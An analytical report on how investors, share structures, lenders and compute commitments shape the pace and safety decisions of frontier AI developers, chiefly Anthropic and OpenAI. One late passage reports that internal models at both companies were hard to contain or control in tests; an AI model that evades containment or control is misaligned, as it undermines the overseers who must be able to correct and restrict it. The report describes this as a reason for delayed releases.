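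Anthropic does tell investors that safety is good for business. Its draft prospectus said the company believed the market would reward trustworthy AI, and Amodei made much the same argument to Dimon. But the timing Marcus noticed is weak evidence that the warnings were marketing, because frontier developers are nearly always raising money. OpenAI had been calling since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capabilities. Marcus also dismissed the promise of cures as hype, and if both warnings and optimistic claims count as marketing, it's hard to think of anything an executive could have said that wouldn't count.

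Sacks's theory could be true even if investors disliked the warnings, since the benefit would come later, from weaker competition. It would explain why Amodei ignored their complaints, but it explains less well why he gave similar warnings before he had a company to protect. In November 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, he told a national security audience in Washington that new AI systems might act too fast for humans to supervise.

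One former OpenAI leader told Weinberg and colleagues that in 2019 the company's safety team prompted a delay of several months in a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, because it worried that GPT-3, which nobody had yet trained, might match humans at most tasks. If the account is right, Amodei's side was willing to hold up its own laboratory's funding over a danger that turned out not to exist, which suggests that its concern was not a marketing tactic.

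Amodei also seems to have accepted costs at Anthropic. In 2025 the finance team complained that filters for conversations about biological weapons were reducing profit margins, and he insisted on keeping them, according to one person quoted in the same profile. Asked about his outspokenness that year for Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, he said he wanted to speak more forcefully because powerful systems were getting closer.

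The simplest explanation is that Amodei believes both the warnings and the promises, and chooses which to stress for each audience. But sincere belief doesn't guarantee restraint. Early in 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited competitors "blazing ahead" and did not mention investors.

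Better evidence may become available. A company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, so readers should be able to compare the June wording with October's. The SEC normally publishes its letters about the drafts only after the sale. If the June draft described extinction more bluntly, those letters might show whether the SEC asked for the change. If the SEC didn't, the lawyers, banks or investors could still have been responsible. Records of what Amodei told fund managers in private would help more, particularly if he sounded calmer with them than with his own staff.

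His speeches over the next year offer another test. Anthropic has had plenty of cash since the listing, so it has less need to please new investors. If he had been holding back to please investors, his warnings should get blunter. If the warnings were mainly there to sell shares, they should fade. If he means them, they should change with the technology and become milder only if researchers get better at controlling it.

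A long fall in the share price would be a harder test. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, told Weinberg and colleagues that Anthropic's need for expensive chips gives investors "tremendous power", because the company has to keep them happy to keep raising money. Investors have less power while Anthropic still has cash, but the company has years of compute bills to pay.

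## Who can force a developer to change course

Investors who can't persuade a chief executive may be able to outvote them, replace the directors or sue. At the largest AI developers, founders or a nonprofit hold most of these powers, so outside shareholders have much less say than their investment would normally give them.

### How Anthropic divides its votes

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Anyone who buys more than half the shares can therefore take control. Anthropic prevented this by creating five classes of share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them in detail.

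| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on ordinary matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
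| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders own only about 10 percent of Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. But the Class F share gives them a majority of ordinary votes, however many new shares the company sells. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

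Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the sale price (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), but those shares have no ordinary votes. If either company sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would become Class A shares, and the buyer would get part of the same 49.9 percent.

Investors often accept terms like these. In Jay Ritter's data, which Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors who care mainly about returns have had little reason to insist on a vote.

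### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company warns that this duty may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

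The law doesn't set how much weight directors should give each interest. They could hold back a profitable model because it seemed dangerous, or release it because the revenue would pay for safety research, and in either case they could claim to have balanced the three interests.

Shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance if they own 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Thousands of investors could meet this test, but few would be likely to win. Courts will generally accept a decision by informed directors with no personal stake in it, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the duty, even if the model might harm them.

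### What the trust can and cannot do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can have up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Four were in office in late October, including former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Their main power is over the board, although one of their four board seats requires additional approval.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's S-1 explicitly states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves and would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

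Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. It can usually do so only through its directors, but it has a direct veto in one situation. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' AI makes much of the risk unavoidable, the board and the trust must both approve it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, calls this a substantive safeguard but asks who would ensure that the company obtained the approvals before a release.

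The trust was not using all its power shortly before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported on 7 October that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, the chief executive, able to break a tie between the two groups.

The founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, according to thezvi, who considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. At Anthropic's valuation, a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars.

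### If shareholders wanted a delayed model released

Suppose Anthropic has finished training a model, but its safety staff want three more months of tests. Google releases a better model in the meantime, Anthropic's share price falls by a third, and several large funds demand that Anthropic release its model immediately.

Management makes the decision, under the board's supervision. If Amodei supports the delay, the funds could propose a resolution at the annual meeting. Even if every Class A share voted for it, the founders' share could defeat it by 50.1 percent to 49.9. If the founders split three to three, with one abstaining, their share would follow the Class A vote and the resolution would pass. Even then, it would probably be only a request, because Delaware law leaves the running of a company to its directors.

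The funds couldn't replace the directors either, because the trust chooses four and the founders' share normally decides the other three. A lawsuit would probably fail if the board had studied the danger and recorded its reasons. As long as most of the founders and the trust's directors support the delay, shareholders have no legal way to end it.

The outcome is less certain if Amodei wants to release the model and the trust wants to wait. The trust could replace the directors it appointed with others who would order a delay, but that might take longer than releasing the model, and the founders and employees might try to overrule the trust. Anthropic's structure is therefore better at protecting management from shareholders than at letting the trust delay a release that management wants.

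Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic's compute commitments for the year to September 2027 come to about $17 billion per 90 days. It had about $230 billion in cash after the listing, and its existing models would keep earning money, so it could afford to wait. A long delay could do more damage if the share price kept falling, because staff own shares and might leave for a rival.

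### How OpenAI's investors helped reverse a dismissal

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors showed that they had considerable power over its board even without a vote. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that a nonprofit controlled the company at the time and that its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. On 17 November the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him.

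When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Many of them also had a financial reason to want him back, since investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Venture capital investors joined the campaign, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

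The directors had the legal right to refuse, but they might have been left running a company with almost no staff. Microsoft's offer was powerful because Microsoft could hire the same people to do similar work on its own compute. An investor with money but no data centres would have found it much harder to make that threat.

Money was only part of the reason OpenAI's board gave way. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the directors never gave the public a detailed explanation for dismissing him. The dispute was also about who should run the company, so it doesn't show that investors would have fought as hard over a delayed model.

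Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, said it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Anthropic's directors do have duties to shareholders, which may make a sudden clash less likely. But its staff also own valuable shares, and its largest backers own the data centres it uses.

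### SoftBank's condition

In 2025 investors used a contract to change OpenAI's structure. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

SoftBank set a stricter condition when it agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in March 2025. It could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its share by the end of December.

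OpenAI already wanted to restructure, partly to make it easier to raise money later, so SoftBank's condition may have affected the timing more than the decision. Investors also didn't get everything OpenAI had first proposed. The company had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the deal.

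SoftBank's leverage also helped OpenAI expand. By meeting SoftBank's condition, OpenAI brought in $20 billion that it might otherwise have lost. The reported terms did not require it to develop models more slowly or test them more thoroughly.

### Who controls OpenAI after the restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them at any time. When the business became a public benefit corporation, the foundation owned about 26 percent of it, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Later share sales dilute these stakes but don't by themselves give new investors the right to choose directors.

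Microsoft's most important rights were commercial. Its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI let it use the company's models and products until 2032, so it could keep selling services based on them even if it disliked how OpenAI was run. Microsoft couldn't order OpenAI to train or release a model.

OpenAI also made safety promises to the attorneys general. On safety and security questions, directors of the business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards and halt a model's release. On paper, these promises protect a delay better than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, and a public official can enforce them.

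But nearly the same people sat on the boards of OpenAI's foundation and the company when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation's directors would largely have been supervising themselves. The foundation also expects to pay for its charitable work with OpenAI shares, so it gains when they rise and has its own financial reason to avoid a long delay. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, own none of the company.

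### What shareholder votes have done at Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares, according to Weinberg. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes. No proposal can pass at either company if its founders oppose it.

In 2024, proposals for a report on misinformation from generative AI won about 17 percent of shareholder votes at Meta and 18 percent at Alphabet. A similar request for openness about AI won about 37 percent that year at Apple, where no founder had a controlling vote.

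The low figures at Meta and Alphabet understate support among outside shareholders. If a founder casts 60 percent of the votes against a proposal and 42 percent of the remaining votes are in favour, the official result is about 17 percent in favour. A result like that may embarrass the directors, but it doesn't oblige them to act. These proposals were also requests for information, so even passing them would not have slowed the development of a model.

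Legal liability has cost Meta far more than any of these votes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised such issues at its meetings for years. The shareholders were right about the risk to their investment but couldn't make Zuckerberg act on it.

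Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other investors, but he has sometimes responded to them. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Meta to cut its staff by a fifth and its capital spending by at least $5 billion a year. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day that week, after it reported poor results and high spending plans. Two weeks later Meta laid off 11,000 people, and its capital spending fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023.

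Weak advertising sales gave Meta its own reasons to save money, so Gerstner's letter may have made little difference. The restraint was also brief, as Meta's capital spending rose to about $39 billion in 2024. Still, the episode is one of the better examples of shareholders restraining a company that builds frontier models, and it happened without a vote.

### When a lender gets a say

After making a loan, a lender has influence mainly through covenants, which are promises the borrower makes in addition to repaying the loan. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion and promises to keep at least $5 billion in cash. It then loses sales because a model is delayed, and its cash falls to $4 billion. It hasn't missed a payment, but it has broken the covenant, so its lenders may be able to demand all $10 billion immediately.

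The developer can't pay, and the lenders may not want to bankrupt it. The lenders can overlook the breach in return for a fee, more interest or a limit on new spending. For that short period, they might be able to block a large order for chips. They might also want the delayed model released to bring in money.

A cross-default clause treats a default on one debt as a default on another, so a missed payment on a $500 million equipment loan could also allow the banks behind a $15 billion credit line to stop lending. Lenders want this protection so they don't have to wait while others take the borrower's remaining cash.

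Information rights require a borrower to send its lenders financial accounts and warn them of trouble. These rights help lenders act early, but a borrower that many lenders want to fund can resist granting them, as Anthropic did in June. Anthropic's lenders also contracted mainly with a special-purpose vehicle, so they had little control over how Anthropic developed its models.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have more influence because the funding they provide depends on its performance. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding has milestones linked to computing capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing them.

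The interest rate on Anthropic's convertible notes from Broadcom similarly depends on whether Anthropic has met its conditions. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, so over five years a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at the normal 9 percent rate and $1.90 billion at the 13 percent penalty rate.

Covenants and revenue targets protect repayment and normally don't cover model safety. Many loan contracts require the borrower to obey the law, so a serious breach of an AI safety law could give lenders a reason to intervene. Without such a law, a developer could release a dangerous model and still meet all its loan terms, whereas holding the model back might make it miss a revenue target.

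### Refusing to fund the next round

An investor with no vote and no covenant can still refuse to put in more money. How much that refusal matters depends on how long the developer can last without new funding. A developer with $60 billion in cash that spends $8 billion a month and earns $4 billion a month has 15 months to find another investor. If a delayed model cuts its income to $2 billion a month, the developer has only 10 months.

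Alphabet and Meta have large earnings from advertising, so a refusal to fund them would have little effect in the short term. OpenAI was still raising money privately in late 2026, so prospective investors could try to set conditions, as SoftBank had done. But an investor who made unusual safety demands would have had to compete with others who didn't.

Anthropic's cash gives it more freedom for now, but covers only about a quarter of its purchase commitments and leases. Customers will have to supply most of the rest. If they don't, Anthropic will need investors again, and its founders can't use their 50.1 percent of the votes to make anyone buy new shares.

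## Company accounts and the pace of development

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 93% of the $141.1 billion that, according to thezvi, it had raised since its founding. The balance had barely changed three months later.

Anthropic reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge, according to Observer. The charge arose because accounting rules required Anthropic to record a larger liability for its convertible notes as the company became more valuable.

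Anthropic's ordinary business was close to breaking even in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million. Costs included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

Anthropic's compute costs also rose in a single quarter from about $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion, or from 48 to 58 percent of revenue. The company usually books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. But customers wanted more that summer than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices.

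### How long Anthropic could pay its bills

Anthropic has commitments of $900.9 billion. It owes $70.7 billion of that for the year to September 2027, or about $5.9 billion a month. At that rate, and with no revenue, the cash it held in June would last 22 months, and the roughly $230 billion it had after its share sale in November would last 39 months.

However, the payments will rise to an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year, because Anthropic owes more than $451 billion by the end of 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment*. Nolan's figures imply that staff and other running costs added about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $18 billion, excluding pay in shares and the donation charge.

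If Anthropic starts in October 2026 with $230 billion and earns *R* billion dollars a year, the cash it has left after *t* years, in billions, is

230 + *Rt* − 18*t* − 70.7 − 117(*t* − 1),

for any *t* from 1 year to the end of 2030.

| Yearly revenue | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Autumn 2028 |
| $34 billion, half the third-quarter rate | Mid-2029 |
| $68 billion, the third-quarter rate | Late 2030 |
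| $81 billion, the rate in October 2026 | After 2030, with about $47 billion left at the end of that year |

Anthropic could therefore pay its existing bills for about four years even if it stopped growing. Its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone.

The calculation leaves out compute that Anthropic has yet to order. It also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected spending under contracts with no fixed amount, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A company whose revenue stayed at $68 billion could meet its commitments for years but would have little left for anything new.

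Asianet Newsable reports a more pessimistic estimate by the investor Michael Burry, who said Anthropic would need its revenue to grow by at least 11.6 percent a month through 2027 to meet its commitments, a rate that would nearly quadruple revenue in a year. Anthropic might need such growth to pay for its compute out of profits and keep expanding, but it has enough cash to pay the bills due in 2027 even if revenue doesn't grow.

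Revenue could also fall. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. In September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted future sales, less than a fifth of what it owed for compute over the following year.

### Ordering compute before knowing the revenue

Amodei told investors in November that compute was "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports him saying that a developer has to decide how much to buy a year or two ahead, without knowing how much revenue new models will bring in. He said a developer that buys too little can't serve its customers or develop new technology, but if it buys too much, "you can financially overextend yourself".

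Suppose a developer expects revenue of either $60 billion or $120 billion next year and needs $1 of compute for every $2 of revenue, which is close to Anthropic's ratio in the second quarter. If it orders $60 billion of compute, it can serve all its customers if revenue reaches $120 billion. If revenue is only $60 billion, it needs just $30 billion of compute and has to pay for another $30 billion that earns nothing. With $50 billion in the bank it can survive that mistake, but with $10 billion it may not, so it might order only $40 billion of compute and turn customers away if demand is high.

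Something similar may explain Anthropic's shortage in 2026. It would have ordered most of its compute for the third quarter between January and September 2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.2 billion. To reserve all the compute it later used in the third quarter, it would have had to commit to spending about eight times that amount.

Lenders might have refused to support such an order. Amodei may have decided it was too risky, or failed to foresee how fast sales would grow. A developer's own fear of running out of money can limit its compute even if no financier turns it down.

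Anthropic's cash now lets it take larger risks. Amodei said the need to secure compute was one of the main reasons the company listed when it did. Hindustan Times reported that the company's purchase commitments, excluding leases, had already grown from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by September 2026. These commitments were growing even as lenders became more cautious.

### OpenAI's smaller plans

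OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). In October it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The target was later cut to $20 billion, which Sky TG24 attributes to doubts about the pace of AI spending, competition from Anthropic's listing, and the fall in technology shares.

The missing $10 billion would cover slightly more than three months of Anthropic's expected payments to SpaceX for compute once all the contracted capacity has arrived. A shortfall of that size could affect OpenAI's plans for 2027. But OpenAI was asking investors to value it at almost two thirds more than in March, and it could have tried a lower valuation if it had needed the last $10 billion urgently.

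Investors had reason to doubt OpenAI's revenue, since the company had missed an internal target by nearly 20 percent. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $40 billion in October, compared with $65 billion at Anthropic in July. OpenAI defended the higher valuation by pointing to its rapid revenue growth since July.

OpenAI reduced its compute plans before credit tightened. In late 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was instead telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, after concern that its plans were too ambitious for its likely revenue.

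The two totals cover different periods. If OpenAI had spread the $1.4 trillion evenly, it would have spent about $875 billion by the end of 2030, so the new plan was roughly 30 percent smaller over those years. It may never have intended to spend evenly, in which case the real cut was smaller. The change is still one of the clearer signs that worries about money reduced a frontier developer's planned compute, though much of the reduction applies to future years. OpenAI hasn't said which future models, if any, it gave up.

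### Meta and Alphabet ask investors for more

The hyperscalers were also using up their cash. In October Meta reported that it had spent more cash in a quarter than it took in, for the first time in more than a decade. It announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares and similar securities over the following months. Its shares fell more than 11 percent in the days after it first proposed a new class of stock, according to The Business Times.

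That fall makes raising the money only slightly more expensive. A company worth $1.5 trillion has to sell new shares equal to 6.5 percent of its existing ones to raise $97.5 billion. If its share price falls by 11 percent, it has to sell 7.3 percent. Meta cut its spending after a much larger fall in 2022, but this time it responded to the shortage of cash by trying to raise more. It may still scale back its plans if buyers don't want the shares.

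Alphabet announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Both companies still have advertising income to fall back on, but they are more exposed to shifts in investor sentiment than when they could pay for every data centre themselves.

### How fast the models were improving

Developers kept releasing models while credit tightened. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Google followed on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. But release dates are a crude measure of progress, because a new version can be a large advance or a minor update.

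METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied progress inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent about 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal data, including data on unreleased models.

TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An index combining scores on many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that most of the acceleration probably came from staff using AI in their research.

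METR also looked for limits that might stop progress over the next 12 months, including too little compute for training or experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one. This is the most direct evidence available that a shortage of compute was not about to halt progress at Anthropic. But METR said its view of the limits had changed several times as it received more data. In the public version, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

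Money may have contributed more than METR's account suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, distinguishes the compute that trains a finished model from the compute that researchers use to test ideas. He uses a formula in which

research progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, including work done by AI, and *C* is the compute available for research and development.

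If AI quadruples useful labour while research compute stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, or 2.9 times as fast if the developer also doubles its research compute. A developer that couldn't pay for the extra compute would advance about a quarter more slowly than one that could, but still twice as fast as before.

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for this expansion reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half. He infers the expansion from the incentive, since Anthropic has not published how much compute its experiments use. If he is right, a future shortage of money could slow research well before it stopped any large training run.

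OpenAI's models were also improving faster. On 22 November the company published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Better prediction of code doesn't translate directly into better performance at useful work, but the faster improvement is consistent with METR's results at Anthropic, even though it was measured at a different company and a different stage of training.

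A developer can speed up and still be slower than it would have been with cheaper financing. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research and tight credit took away a tenth of the gain, outsiders would see only that the pace had nearly doubled.

### When a squeeze would show up in models

The compute for the November releases came mostly from older contracts. To estimate when tighter credit could affect a model, it helps to separate the wait for chips from the time a developer needs to train and test the model on them.

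The wait depends on how the developer gets its compute. SpaceX already had data centres running when it agreed in May 2026 to supply Anthropic, and it expected to deliver all the capacity, including later additions, by December. Google and Broadcom agreed in April 2026 to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, but only from 2027 through 2031, according to InterCapital. Meta's Hyperion is due to open about four years after its financing.

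Training and testing add several months. Anthropic's prospectus describes training runs as lasting weeks or months, according to Financial Express. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one of the internal models METR examined finished training in July 2026, and that Anthropic had not released it when METR published its report on 5 November. The table assumes that training and testing together take 3 to 9 months, and that a loan fell through in October 2026.

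| Source of compute | Wait for chips | When the first affected model would be due |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data centre | Up to 7 months | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Capacity booked ahead | 12 to 18 months | Early 2028 to early 2029 |
| Large new campus | 3 to 4 years | 2030 or 2031 |

By these rough estimates, a developer that books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead would feel most of the effect of that autumn's tighter credit from 2028 onward, so no one can rule out a later effect by looking at the pace of development in November 2026. The effect could come much sooner if a neocloud goes bankrupt in the middle of a contract, or if a developer cancels experiments immediately because it expects to have less money later.

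The effect may also be hard to recognise by then, because other companies may have taken over the cancelled projects and more efficient methods may let developers do more with the same chips.

### What else was in short supply

Extra money would have done little for Anthropic's models in the autumn of 2026, because the binding constraint was compute. Anthropic had more than $130 billion unspent, yet it couldn't fully serve its customers with the compute it had booked in advance. Another $10 billion in September would have gone mainly to outbidding other companies for the same scarce capacity. However, a loan to a neocloud that could not afford to fill an empty building might have given Anthropic more compute to rent.

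The shortage has several physical causes. Anthropic told investors that it competes for compute with much richer companies, many of which own data centres or design their own chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and Anthropic did not expect factories elsewhere to reduce dependence on Taiwan much in the foreseeable future. A cheaper loan can help one developer get chips that another would have bought, but new factories take a long time to build.

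Electricity is another limit. In late September Anthropic agreed to commit $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, according to a Financial Times report cited by Observer. In June the US federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Cheap finance can ease a power shortage by letting a developer build its own power plant instead of waiting for the grid, though the plant still needs permits, fuel and time to build.

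Construction also depends on local politics. Sky TG24 reports that protests from the United States to Finland had stopped some data centres, and that investors wanted stricter terms partly because they worried about delays.

Safety decisions can delay a model even when its developer has enough money and chips. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic abruptly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, then restored it in early July after reworking their safeguards. The suspension kept customers from using two of Anthropic's strongest models for several weeks and did not involve a lender.

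Longer delays may follow. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

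Holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow development. Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models in their research, and those with access to the most capable one estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are unreliable, but they suggest that a model can speed up work on its successor without being released to customers. Rarer releases in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence of slower research, and safety concerns would be at least as plausible a cause as expensive credit.

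### Whether fixed bills hurried releases

A developer that holds back a model still has to pay for its compute. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported in September that about 80 percent of the infrastructure spending Anthropic had disclosed was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic also earns most of its revenue from recent models.

If a delayed release led customers to cut their spending by a fifth for three months, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. That is less than 2 percent of the cash it had after listing. The same delay could bankrupt a developer with equally large bills and only $3 billion in cash. In late 2026, Anthropic had little reason to hurry for fear of missing a payment, although it might still have feared losing customers permanently.

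Fixed bills could also affect how a developer divides its compute. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that only $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 supported paying customers. Most of the rest presumably went on training and research. A company that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them can't save money by training less, but it can raise revenue by using those chips to serve customers instead.

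Each dollar of compute for paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue in that half-year, so a developer short of cash would be strongly tempted to shift compute from research to customers. It would then release its existing models as widely as possible but make slower progress on the next one. When demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter, Anthropic could afford to buy short-term compute instead of relying entirely on chips it had set aside for research.

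Little public evidence shows that the need to pay bills led a developer to hurry a particular release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day before it began meeting investors, which could help sell shares, but a release that month could also have been planned long before. Google had no comparable need to satisfy new shareholders or pay rent from model sales, yet it released four models in seven weeks, so competition alone seems enough to keep releases frequent.

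Some of Anthropic's decisions went against its immediate financial interest. It suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same month that it confidentially filed to sell shares and obtained its first large chip loan. In August it cut off customers who had violated its policies. They had supplied an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue from January to September, or roughly $2 billion. Some may have been rivals using Claude's answers to train their own models, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove them. A developer that badly needed cash would have found both decisions much harder.

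Internal records would give stronger evidence. If a developer repeatedly shortened its safety tests just before large payments came due, and not at other times, the payments would be a likely cause. Embedded evaluators could look for that pattern if they could see the payment schedule as well as the test results.
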